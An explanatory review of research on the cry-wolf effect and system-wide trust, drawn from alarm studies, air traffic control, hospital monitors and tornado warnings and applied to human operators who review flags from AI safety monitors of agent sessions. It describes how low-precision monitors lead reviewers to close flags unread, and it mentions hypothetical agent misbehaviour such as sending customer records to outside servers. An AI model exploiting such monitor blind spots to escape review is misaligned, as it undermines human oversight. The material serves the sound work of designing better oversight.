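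Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found evidence against a clean separation between compliance and reliance in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006 technical report; journal article 2007). They had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge for failures. One group had no alarm, another had a perfect one, and two had imperfect ones. In 80 trials, half of them with a failure, one imperfect alarm gave 32 false alarms and no misses, and the other gave 32 misses and no false alarms. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

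Compliance changed as Meyer's account predicts. After a true alarm, students responded in 1.69 seconds if their alarm often gave false warnings, compared with 0.41 seconds if it was perfect and 0.37 if it often missed failures. But false alarms seemed to reduce reliance too. The alarm that gave false warnings never missed a failure, so students could have given the joystick their full attention while it was silent. But their average tracking error during these silences was 243, compared with 182 for the group whose alarm missed failures and about 100 for the group with the perfect alarm.

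Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to see the whole system as error-prone. They also consider whether students were looking at the gauge early to prepare for the next alarm, but doubt it because those students responded more slowly.

Early glances could still explain the effect. Students may have checked the gauge because they expected an alarm, which sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, rather than because they doubted the silence. The effect also appeared in trials without an alarm, but each student had only eight of those and couldn't know in advance which they were.

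Wickens and Colcombe got a different result with student pilots, who did a tracking task similar to flying while an alert warned them of approaching aircraft. Lowering the alert's threshold raised false alerts from 10 to 16 per 80 aircraft and cut misses from 10 to 4. The pilots complied less but did better at the tracking task, as Meyer's account predicts. The two findings are compatible because the pilots' extra false alerts came with fewer misses, whereas Dixon and colleagues' students got 32 false alarms with no benefit over the perfect alarm.

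Someone who doubts a gauge alarm can check the gauge, but the example company's operator can't read the roughly 99,000 sessions that go unflagged each week. If false flags did reduce the operator's reliance on an AI monitor, the operator would have to respond in some other way, such as by giving the agents less work.

### Why obvious mistakes can cost more

Suppose a monitor flags an agent for deleting a file right after the user asked it to. An operator may conclude that a monitor that gets this wrong can't be much use on harder cases. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) studied this kind of reaction. According to Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, their work indicates that people distrust a detection system and underestimate its reliability when it fails on images that look easy to them. Misses and false alarms on these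 images did similar damage to trust.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people judge an AI system by what humans find easy or hard. If a person can't add two small numbers, it's sensible to doubt their calculus. The same inference can mislead when applied to an AI system, which may fail at something easy for humans and still do well at something hard. In laboratory experiments, this habit distorted people's expectations and could lead them to choose poorly whether to use a system.

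The abstract of another version of the paper, in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?*, describes a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice. Unhelpful answers that were less similar to what a person would have expected significantly reduced users' trust and engagement, even though they were no worse than other unhelpful answers as evidence of the system's quality. By analogy, a false flag about something plainly irrelevant could reduce trust in a monitor more than a false flag about something that looked suspicious.

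Müller measured the effect of obvious misses. In the first of three experiments, 33 people watched image sequences in which a simulated AI highlighted people near railway tracks, and rated its performance from 0 to 100. The average rating was 95 when the AI highlighted everyone. It fell to 66 when the AI missed people who were hard to see and to 54 when it missed people in plain sight, so most of the drop came from missing anyone at all.

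The danger to the missed person mattered even more. When the missed person was hard to see, the average rating was 36 if they were on the tracks close to the train and 82 if they were far away and clear of the tracks. Müller had told participants that the AI could not assess danger.

A larger experiment found that errors on easy tasks had much the same effect as errors on hard ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults an AI tool's ten attempts to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of $0.50 if it succeeded.

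More errors reduced the average bid, from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. People who saw errors on easy diagrams bid $0.23 on average and those who saw errors on hard ones bid $0.25, but the difference was not statistically significant. Errors on easy diagrams did lower people's stated expectations of AI more, so they may affect people's opinions of AI more than their use of it.

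Anthis and colleagues also showed participants a summary of the results, such as the percentage of errors, before they bid. The summary may have led people to rely on the overall results and pay less attention to which diagrams had failed. If so, showing operators a monitor's running record might reduce the damage from one silly flag, but the experiment did not test that.

### Experiments with security alerts

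Reading security alerts is more like an AI monitor operator's job than watching a gauge. For a master's thesis, *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, Roden (2019) analysed how 51 people, mostly students, each handled 50 simulated alerts. Every alert concerned an account that had logged in from two distant cities within a short time. Participants decided whether to escalate it to a senior analyst, using a guide to travel times and other clues. Half the alerts were false for one group, and 96% were false for the other.

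The second group took about 19 minutes, compared with 14 for the first. Only 17% of the second group's escalations were correct, compared with 75% of the first group's, but it caught 98% of the real attacks, compared with 84%. Roden suggests that people who see mostly harmless activity learn what it looks like, so attacks stand out.

The 98% is weak evidence because the second group saw only two real attacks, and Roden had designed one of them to be obvious. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) appears to reanalyse the same sessions, but counts seven of the second group's alerts as real, which makes its share of false alerts 86%. On that count, the second group caught 69% of real attacks on average and the first caught 78%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The recount removes the apparent advantage of more false alerts,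 but doesn't establish that more false alerts made people miss more attacks.

Neither analysis tests source discounting very well. Participants had to judge every alert, had no other work, and never learned whether they were right, so they had little reason or opportunity to discount the source. The results are better evidence of how false alerts affect people who do read them. The second group spent about 21 seconds on each alert, compared with 16 for the first, and passed more false alerts to the imaginary senior analyst. One participant explained doing this "so that a threat would not go unnoticed".

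The 2023 paper also discusses an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in which people became worse at spotting malicious emails as those emails became rarer. The effect appeared when 99% of the emails were harmless, and many AI monitors have a similar share of false flags. An operator who trusts a monitor and opens every flag might therefore still fail to recognise the real ones.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to directly replicate Roden's experiment. The nearest recent work is *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026), in which four working security analysts made 13,798 decisions about past alerts. Three of them reviewed the same unranked queue and escalated 62%, 24% and 17% of it. Professionals can evidently differ as widely as students do, though three people are too few to show why.

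### What short sessions with students leave out

The students in Manzey and colleagues' experiments learned the alarm's record from complete feedback during practice and then saw it in a table. An operator who closes flags without reading them gets no such feedback, so these experiments can't show how a bad early record causes lasting distrust. They also can't show whether people keep checking for months. In the second experiment, students ignored slightly fewer alarms in the second round than in the first, but each round lasted only about 13 minutes.

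Real problems were also much more common than in most AI monitoring, where an operator might wait weeks for the first true alarm. Even at 10% precision, a student got about four true alarms per round, which may have been enough to make checking feel worthwhile.

The stakes were different too. Students lost two points whether they missed a bad container or reworked a good one, and Manzey and colleagues think this may have made the students more willing to ignore alarms in the first experiment. But acting on an alarm took only a click, which may have made them more willing to obey the reliable ones. Stopping an agent in the middle of a customer's work takes more effort and might annoy the customer.

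Experience in cybersecurity could change the results in either direction. Professionals may recognise real problems faster, but they have also had years to learn which alarms their colleagues ignore. Roden's experiment couldn't separate the effect of experience from that of the false alert rate, because only two participants had a background in cybersecurity and both were in the group with 50% false alerts.

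## Testing the prediction in hospitals, air traffic control and storm warnings

Nurses, air traffic controllers and people who live in tornado country get warnings from the same source for years, and ignoring a real one can be fatal. If the laboratory findings hold in the field, these people should respond more slowly or less often where more of their warnings are false. Nurses do slow down after a run of useless alarms, but American air traffic controllers seem not to, and studies of tornado warnings have had conflicting results.

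### Controllers who act before the alert

En route controllers direct aircraft cruising between airports. Their computers follow each aircraft by radar and raise a conflict alert when two are about to come closer than the rules allow, which controllers call a loss of separation. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, analysed the radar tracks for 497 of these alerts at five US facilities. For each alert, they worked out whether it was true, whether an aircraft then changed its path, how long that took and whether the aircraft lost separation. They counted a change of path as a response by the controller.

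Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. Controllers at the facilities with the most false alerts showed no sign of a cry-wolf effect. They didn't ignore more of the true alerts or react to them later, and their aircraft didn't lose separation more often. Controllers had often dealt with the conflict before the alert sounded.

The journal article from the same project, *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009), reports 495 alerts, of which 45% were false, with a range from 28 to 58%. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the extra unanswered alerts were true. When a conflict between two aircraft was hard to visualise, however, controllers relied more on the alerting system but complied with it less, so they may have been waiting for alerts that they then doubted. Wickens and colleagues saw no need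 for substantial changes to the algorithms, but suggested modifying the system to help with such conflicts.

The finding conflicts with the laboratory research less than it appears to. Even at the worst centre, about 42% of alerts were true. At about that precision, most people in the laboratory also responded promptly, or checked the alarm if they could, as controllers can by looking at their screens. The US data therefore can't show what controllers would do if only one alert in fifty were true.

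Other research on US controllers shows how hard it is to interpret an ignored alert. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) found that most of the alerts it examined got no response, in many cases because the alert was so brief. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of en route conflict alerts and 91% of en route low-altitude warnings were nuisances. That estimate was based partly on how often and when controllers responded, so it can't also show that they were right to ignore those alerts.

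#### An airspace where almost every alert is false

A system in West Africa has a precision much closer to that of an AI monitor. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) examined all 315 short-term conflict alerts that the system raised between January and November 2023. Three experienced controllers reviewed each alert and judged only two to be valid, which gives a precision of 0.6% and a false-alarm share of 99.4% (the paper prints 99.9% and 99.99%).

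Most of the false alerts occurred when radar didn't match the position reports that aircraft broadcast. The system combines the two, and when they didn't line up, it displayed one aircraft as two and warned that they were about to collide. In 229 cases only one aircraft was involved, and in 29 there was none. Controllers caused some of the other false alerts by closing an aircraft's flight record shortly before the aircraft left their airspace, which they knew could set off an alert.

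In a survey of 26 controllers, 73% said the false alerts increased their workload and 38% said the alerts reduced their awareness of the traffic. Seven (27%) said they simply suppressed the alerts, and the other 19 said they analysed each one before acknowledging it. The controllers who suppressed the alerts blamed their frequency, but the system raised slightly less than one a day for the whole airspace. That seems too few to cause ordinary alert fatigue, so source discounting is a more likely explanation.

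No false or missed alert led to a recorded incident. Diack and colleagues suggest that controllers anticipated conflicts themselves, with the help of other, accurate alerts, including one that compares flight plans to find conflicts much earlier. But the study had no comparison group with a better alert, and a survey can't show whether the 19 controllers examined alerts as carefully as they said. With only two valid alerts in eleven months, the lack of incidents is weak evidence that ignoring the alerts is safe.

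### Nurses and bedside alarms

Hospital monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, breathing, blood pressure or oxygen level passes a set limit. An alarm can be correct and still need no action, as when crying raises a child's heart rate. *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide and colleagues, 2015) therefore classed an alarm as actionable only if it led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation at the bedside.

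Researchers filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 patients in a children's hospital for a total of 210 hours, using up to six cameras in a room. Half the patients were in intensive care and half were on a general ward. In intensive care, 12.9% of the alarms about a patient's condition were actionable, compared with 1.0% on the ward. When a potentially critical type of alarm sounded with no clinician in the room, the researchers timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through a window or door. They compared these times with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

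| Unit | Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Half answered within | Three-quarters answered within | Modelled response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 2.8 min |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 5.3 min |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.5 min |
| Ward | 0–29 | 9.8 min | 17.8 min | 7.7 min |
| Ward | 30–79 | 11.6 min | 22.4 min | 11.5 min |
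| Ward | 80 or more | 8.3 min | 57.6 min | 15.6 min |

In a statistical model fitted to all the responses, response times at least double between the lowest and highest numbers of alarms on both units, although the difference between the two higher categories could be due to chance.

The last row shows why an average response time can mislead. After 80 or more useless alarms on the ward, nurses answered half of the next alarms within 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than in quiet periods, but a quarter went unanswered for nearly an hour or longer. The row covers only 58 alarms, probably from very few patients, so the exact figure isn't reliable. Still, anyone who monitors how operators respond to flags should look at the slowest responses as well as the typical ones.

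The slowdown fits the cry-wolf effect, but it has other possible explanations. Nearly all the alarms were non-actionable, so nurses who had heard more useless alarms had also heard more alarms overall, and could have been tired or busy as well as distrustful. The sample was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill each patient was. The nurses also knew the researchers were filming them, and four said this made them respond faster. Most importantly, too few alarms were actionable to show whether nurses were slow to reach the children who needed help.

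Most alarms on the ward sent a text to the nurse's phone with the room number and the word "monitor", but not what was wrong. A nurse outside the room could judge the alarm only by the child's recent record and what they remembered of the child's condition.

Bonafide's team later filmed 551 hours of care on a medical unit, with 38 nurses and 100 children. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms*, only 50 of 11,745 alarms (0.4%) were actionable, and the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) lists the severity of the patient's condition, the number of patients per nurse and how long the nurse had been working among the influences on response time. So even when alarms are equally unreliable, nurses don't respond to every patient's alarms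 in the same way.

Busy periods also slow the response to some alarms more than others. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, collected 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments. Staff confirmed high-severity alarms after a median of 11 seconds and low-severity ones after 132 seconds. At the rates they found, 100 extra alarms an hour would delay confirmation by about 0.8 seconds for high-severity alarms and 21 seconds for low-severity ones. Staff seem to keep responding quickly to the alarms they consider most important, which they can do only if the severity label is informative. However, confirming an alarm doesn't prove that anyone went to the patient.

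Clinicians sometimes stop relying on a source of alerts completely. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said that the hospital's records system gave no effective alerts, so staff didn't rely on them, "so there's no fatigue involved there". A survey that asked this clinician only about fatigue would miss this problem. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026), a research review, found that 30 of the 48 studies that examined alerts reported mainly negative effects. In some cases, staff ignored or deliberately disabled the alarms.

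### Clinicians and AI warnings

Hospitals now also use AI models that predict which patients will deteriorate. These resemble AI safety monitors in that they estimate a risk from many pieces of data, and a clinician then has to decide whether to investigate.

*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study of one such model in a South Korean hospital. The model used four routine vital signs to calculate a score from 0 to 100 and raised an alert at 95 or above. A rapid response team reviewed the alerts and advised the ward staff, who could choose not to act. Of 35,627 admissions, 2,906 triggered an alert, and staff reassessed or treated 48.4% of those patients within 24 hours.

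About 1.6% of patients with an alert had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 0.07% of patients without an alert. If only alerts followed by an arrest count as correct, their precision was close to the 1.8% of the example company's monitor. That standard is probably too strict, because staff may have prevented some arrests and some patients deteriorated in other ways. Even so, staff acted on nearly half of the alerts although few were followed by an arrest, and that share is far higher than probability matching would suggest.

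The patients staff acted on had higher risk scores when the alert sounded, so the clinicians probably responded to how ill a patient looked as well as to the alert's record. Cardiac arrests followed in 1.06% of these patients, compared with 2.07% of the others. That is only about 15 arrests against 31, and staff decided which patients were in each group, so the alerts may have helped less than the figures suggest. Some of the researchers work for the model's maker. The trial supports the idea that clinicians can use an alert with low precision, but it doesn't test the cry-wolf effect, because it didn't compare wards with more and fewer false alerts.

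Warnings about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, are often false too. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), a model flagged 62% of hospital stays with sepsis and 12.4% of those without it. Because only 3.3% of stays involved sepsis, just 14.5% of the alerts were correct, or about six false alerts for each true one. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) reports that the accuracy of a widely used model from Epic, a maker of hospital software, differed considerably between institutions, so clinicians could be right to trust it at some hospitals and distrust it at others.

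The same evaluation compared the model with clinicians' own recognition of sepsis. The original version did poorly on this test, and the new one did moderately well. A correct alert may still be useless if it arrives after staff have noticed the problem, and someone who receives many such alerts has good reason to stop reading them, even if the model's precision is acceptable.

### Tornado warnings and casualties

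The US National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. By this definition, about three-quarters of its warnings are false alarms. This share varies from place to place, so researchers can check whether people fare worse where it is higher.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in places where a larger share of warnings had been false alarms. They studied tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and held other factors constant. A local false alarm ratio one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation between places) was associated with 12 to 29% more expected deaths and 14 to 32% more injuries. The result held when they measured the ratio over different areas and periods.

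They also estimated that a fall in the national false-alarm ratio over those years had reduced deaths by 4 to 11%. False alarms and the length of advance warning had effects of about the same size, so in their view the Weather Service couldn't save lives by trading more false alarms for more detected tornadoes, or the reverse.

The tornado evidence is the most worrying from the field because it concerns deaths and injuries, but it doesn't show how people responded to warnings. Places where tornadoes are hard to forecast might also have storms that are harder to escape, for example, and a statistical model can adjust only for differences that researchers have measured.

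*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports four surveys with a total of 4,162 respondents in the southeastern United States. Neither the actual false alarm ratio in a person's county nor the number of warnings there predicted whether they took protective action. Respondents overestimated the accuracy of warnings, and their estimates of the false alarm ratio did not correlate with the actual ratios. Those who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter or other precautions.

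#### Why people don't know the ratio

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) found the same gap between perceived and actual ratios, but reached a different conclusion about behaviour. They telephoned 804 households after 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010, within about a month of each event, and asked what people had done. They compared the answers with the three-year false alarm ratio for each household's county.

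Most counties had a false alarm ratio above 50%, but 65% of people rated the frequency of false alarms as 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10. The actual ratio didn't significantly predict these ratings once the researchers took other factors into account.

One reason is that the Weather Service doesn't announce which warnings were false or actively publicise the yearly false-alarm ratio, so people have to judge from what they see and hear. A family in a basement may never learn whether a tornado touched down on the other side of the county. Most of the interviews also followed a real tornado, which was probably fresher in people's minds than earlier false alarms.

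People also mean different things by a false alarm. About 41% of respondents described it as a reasonable warning about something that then didn't happen, 35% as a warning without good cause, and 7% as a siren test or a malfunction. One person said that "there really is no such thing as a false alarm with tornadoes". People who trusted their local weather forecasters more gave lower ratings, so the answers partly reflect how people feel about the forecaster.

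But people in counties with higher actual ratios were less likely to act. The effect was −0.020 on the log-odds scale for each percentage point, so a ratio ten points higher reduced the odds of taking any protective action by about 18%:

e^(−0.020 × 10) = 0.82

If 70% of households acted in one county, about 66% would act in a county with a false-alarm ratio ten percentage points higher. The effect on taking shelter was larger, with odds about 39% lower for the same difference. People's own ratings of how common false alarms were did not predict what they did.

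It's puzzling that a ratio people don't know could affect their behaviour. They may learn from experience without being able to put a number on it. Someone who has sheltered several times for nothing might be slower to go down to the basement again but still praise the forecasters. Local broadcasters might also pass on warnings less urgently where many prove false. Or some other difference between counties, correlated with the ratio, may explain the behaviour. Trainor and colleagues urge caution and say that parts of the causal explanation are missing.

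The sample is another reason for caution. It included 804 households but only 17 events, so the county ratio could take no more than 17 different values, and neighbours had all experienced the same storm. Only 11% of the households the researchers tried to reach took part. Lim and colleagues had many more respondents, but from a single region. Together, the studies make a modest cry-wolf effect plausible for tornado warnings, and they give fairly good evidence that people can't report the ratio that is supposed to cause it.

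### What could reconcile the findings

Four differences between the settings probably explain much of the disagreement: whether people have other evidence, how expert they are, what they give up by responding, and whether they find out if the warning was true. The table leaves out expertise, which is hard to compare between jobs.

| Setting | Share of warnings that are real | Other evidence | Cost of responding | Outcome known? | Sign of a cry-wolf effect |
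|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US air traffic control | 55% | Radar screen | Low | Usually | None found |
| West African air traffic control | 0.6% | Radar screen, better alerts | Low | Usually | A quarter suppress the alert |
| Children's intensive care | 13% | Only in the room | Leaving other work | On arrival | Slower responses |
| Children's ward | 1% | Only in the room | Leaving other patients | On arrival | Slower responses |
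| Tornado warnings | 25% | Sky, television, neighbours | Minutes in a shelter | Often not | Disputed |

The most important factor is whether people have evidence other than the alerts. An air traffic controller watches the traffic continuously and often acts before an alert sounds, so the alert's poor record is unlikely to do harm. The Children's Hospital Association's *How one hospital reduced EMR alerts by 52* (2026) describes a similar case. Staff noticed deteriorating children before the early warning system did, so the hospital switched off the system's alerts. It found no evidence that staff then took longer to call for help.

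A study can therefore fail to find harm either because people still heed the warnings or because they ignore them but notice the danger anyway. The West African controllers who suppressed alerts had discounted the source, but they could still use a screen and other alerts. An operator who oversees thousands of agent sessions has no such backup, because the company bought the monitor to find problems that nobody would otherwise see.

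Other evidence can also lead people to dismiss the most useful warnings. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (2026) describes a pattern in which clinicians accept AI when it confirms what they already think, but are reluctant to defer to it when it disagrees. They may therefore accept warnings that add little and dismiss the only sign of something they have missed.

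Expertise makes evidence other than the warning more useful. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, a nurse named Hart is ordered to give a patient intravenous fluids because an AI system has flagged sepsis. Hart sees that the patient has a dialysis catheter, realises that her failing kidneys may not cope with the fluids, and refuses. Someone with less training might have obeyed or ignored the alert without knowing why the usual response was dangerous.

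Experienced people may also value warnings less. In *Quantifying Healthcare Provider Perceptions of a Novel Deep Learning Algorithm* (2025), a survey about an AI sepsis alert, clinicians with up to five years of experience found the alert more useful than their senior colleagues did. This would be source discounting if the senior clinicians valued the alert less because they had seen more false alarms over the years, but they may have just needed it less. The survey results can't distinguish between these explanations.

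In the modelled times, ward nurses responded more slowly than intensive care nurses at every level of alarms. Having more patients to look after could explain this. Ward nurses typically had two to four patients instead of one or two, so answering an alarm more often meant leaving another child. This fits the laboratory finding that people ignore more alarms when they have extra work. But the ward's alarms were also much less likely to be actionable, so the comparison can't show how much of the delay was due to having more patients.

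How well people can judge a source of warnings depends on whether they learn what happened after each one. A nurse who walks into the room usually sees at once whether the alarm mattered, and after a few hundred alarms has a fairly accurate idea of how reliable they are. People get much poorer feedback on tornado warnings, so their impressions depend more on their trust in the forecaster. Good feedback encourages people to discount a poor monitor, but it also gives them a chance to notice when the monitor has improved.

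These explanations have been only partly tested. In the laboratory, Manzey and colleagues varied how easily people could check a warning and how much other work they had, but the field studies differ in all four ways at once, and also in the share of warnings that are real.

### People who review flags about AI misbehaviour

None of these field studies involved people who review flags about AI misbehaviour, and it is unclear whether anyone has tested such reviewers directly. OpenAI and Anthropic have published error rates for their monitors, but these don't show whether reviewers get slower or more careless as false flags accumulate. Roden's experiment with security alerts is closer to the task, but it was a poor test of source discounting. Software maintainers who receive AI-written security reports have a longer history with an unreliable source, though those reports are about faults in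 code, not an AI's conduct.

For now, a company has to predict how its reviewers will behave by comparing their situation with those researchers have studied. Someone who uses a single coding agent is in some ways like an air traffic controller. They know what they asked for and can often see what the agent did, so being able to check flags quickly may be enough to keep them reading, even if most flags are false. An operator who gets an alert with little detail about a stranger's session is more like a ward nurse whose phone shows only a room number and the word "monitor". The operator may be worse off, because the nurse can walk to the room and check.

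A direct test would take a long time with real flags alone. Suppose a worse record reduces the share of real flags that reviewers open from 90% to 70%. Researchers would need about 60 real flags under each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A reviewer who receives 80 flags a week from the example company's monitor would need about 42 weeks to get 60 real ones. The researchers would also need another way to find out which unopened flags were real.

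## Judging whether distrust will spread from one monitor to others

A company that runs AI agents often has several monitors, each looking for a different kind of problem. Suppose the example company keeps its old monitor, which raises 1,018 flags a week, 18 of them real, and adds a second that looks only for agents sending customer records to outside servers. The new monitor raises 8 flags a week, 5 of them real. Operators who no longer trust the old monitor might still read the new one's flags, or they might close those unread too.

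Researchers say people have component-specific trust when they judge each aid on its own record, and system-wide trust when they judge several aids as one unit, so that a bad one lowers trust in the rest. An aid is any automatic system that helps a person with a task.

Take the operator from earlier who finds a flag worth checking only if its precision is above 2.5%. With component-specific trust, this operator ignores the old monitor and reads all 8 flags from the new one, which has a precision of 63%. With system-wide trust, the operator goes by the combined record:

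combined precision = (18 + 5) / (1,018 + 8) = 2.2%

The combined record is below the minimum, so the operator closes every flag, including the five real ones that the company bought the new monitor to get. The noisiest monitor largely determines the combined record because it raises most of the flags.

Pooling can also make an operator trust a bad monitor more. If the new monitor raised 80 flags a week and 50 were real, the combined precision would be 6.2%, and the same operator would start reading the old monitor's flags again.

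Most people probably fall between the two extremes. Researchers usually look for a "pull-down effect", which is any loss of trust in a good aid when it is used alongside a bad one, and they count even a partial loss as system-wide trust. People in a study that reports system-wide trust may therefore still have been able to tell the aids apart.

### Gauges with one bad aid

Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, tested the two hypotheses on 36 people. Participants did a tracking task that simulated flying a drone while watching two gauges for failures. Each gauge had its own aid. According to Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, the aids were 100, 85 or 75% reliable, and participants could agree with or ignore them. Participants combined their experience of both aids into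 one impression of how reliable the whole system was, so an unreliable aid reduced their trust in a reliable one.

The bad aid made up half of the two-gauge system, and the participants were a small group from one university. Rice and Geels (2010) therefore used four gauges, three with perfect aids and one with an imperfect aid. They also dropped the flying task, and their bad aid missed failures instead of raising false alarms. Distrust still spread. Winter, Rice and Reid, in *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*, add that it spread even when the researchers gave participants accurate, detailed information about each aid's reliability.

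*Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) describes a similar experiment with four gauges and aids that were either 70% or 100% reliable. Information and feedback about the aids improved people's overall performance, but their rates of agreement with each aid still showed largely system-wide trust. The two experiments are so alike that they may not be independent evidence. Still, the result is discouraging because telling operators each monitor's precision is the cheapest remedy a company could try.

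Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark (2013) increased the number of gauges to eight, with seven perfect aids and one that was 70% reliable and produced either false alarms or misses. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013), which seems to describe the same experiment, reports that both kinds of error reduced trust in the perfect aids. False alarms did more damage, affecting both compliance and reliance, as Dixon and colleagues had found with a single aid. This is a problem for AI monitors because nearly all the errors that operators see are false flags.

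The reliability figures in these experiments are easy to misread because they cover all cases, including those where an aid correctly stays silent. By that measure, the example company's old monitor is about 99% reliable, because it ignores nearly all harmless sessions. If half the trials in the eight-gauge experiment contained a failure, an aid that was 70% reliable and gave only false alarms would have had a precision of about 63%. Distrust may therefore have spread from an aid as precise as the company's good monitor.

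Distrust of one bad aid should spread less when there are more good aids, at least if people average the reliability of all of them. One aid that is 70% reliable and one perfect aid average 85%, while the same aid and seven perfect ones average 96%. But this average weights every aid equally, and a bad AI monitor can raise a hundred times as many flags as a good one.

### Passengers who imagine a failure

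Several studies have asked people to imagine a failure instead of showing them one. Winter and colleagues asked 98 people from European countries to imagine a four-hour flight. In one version, the oxygen masks dropped by mistake and the pilot explained that the automation had failed but there was no emergency. Participants rated their trust in the masks, autopilot, flaps, landing gear and seat video screens from −3 to +3. Those who read about the failure gave lower ratings overall, and in most cases trust in the other devices fell nearly as far as trust in the masks.

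Rice and colleagues repeated the exercise with 94 Americans. They asked another 120 to imagine a rental car whose low-fuel light came on when the tank was almost full. That false alarm lowered people's trust in the car's cruise control, backup camera, power steering and antilock brakes.

Rice and colleagues also looked for traits that predict who spreads their distrust, including age, income, education and familiarity with automation. The only predictor they found was how negatively people said they felt when automated devices fail, which accounted for 21% of the variation in the aircraft study and 18% in the car study. Their conclusion that system-wide trust affects all sorts of people seems too strong, because only 49 and 61 people read about a failure, and such small groups could easily hide an effect of familiarity with automation. Participants also reported their feelings after reading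 the story, so it may have influenced both the feelings and the trust they reported.

Distrust can spread to people too. Mehta and Rice, in *System Wide Trust*, gave the oxygen mask story to 392 people in India and the United States. The failure lowered their trust in the pilot, the co-pilot, the flight attendants, the maintenance manager and even the airline's chief executive. Emotion partly explained the drop. A bad monitor might likewise lead a company's staff to take the safety team less seriously.

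Some of this distrust may be reasonable. A passenger knows only that the landing gear belongs to the same aircraft as the faulty masks, and poor maintenance could have affected both. People in the gauge experiments had less reason to generalize, because they could watch the good aids get things right. An operator who has just met a new monitor is more like the passenger. If the new monitor uses the same underlying model as the old one, or if the same team set both thresholds, the old one's false flags are evidence about the new one. Distrust is harder to justify when the monitors have nothing in common.

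### People who kept the aids apart

The earliest experiments found component-specific trust, according to the research review in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022). In 1992 and 1994, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, which they could control by hand or leave to the automation. One subsystem sometimes failed, and people's trust in it could change without affecting their trust in the other two.

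Participants in those experiments used the plant over several days. Lopez and colleagues know of only one other study of this kind that lasted as long, and it also found that people trusted each component separately. In most other studies of this kind, people used the system for less than an hour. Operators may start by judging the whole system and learn to separate its parts later, but nobody seems to have tracked the same people long enough to find out.

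An unreliable drone also didn't significantly reduce experienced fighter pilots' trust in reliable ones. Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and colleagues tested 13 active and retired pilots in a realistic cockpit simulator for *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?* According to Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms*, each pilot watched four drones at a time, reported any odd behaviour and chose one drone to strike a ground target. Four of the six scenarios included an unreliable drone, which the pilots found more work to deal with.

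The pilots are much closer to professional operators than students are, but 13 people are too few to rule out a pull-down effect. A simple comparison within a group that size has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is large, roughly 0.85 standard deviations or more. Lyons warned that the study was small and needed repeating. The task may also have encouraged pilots to compare the drones, because they had to choose one for the strike. An operator who just works through a queue of flags has less reason to compare the monitors that raised them.

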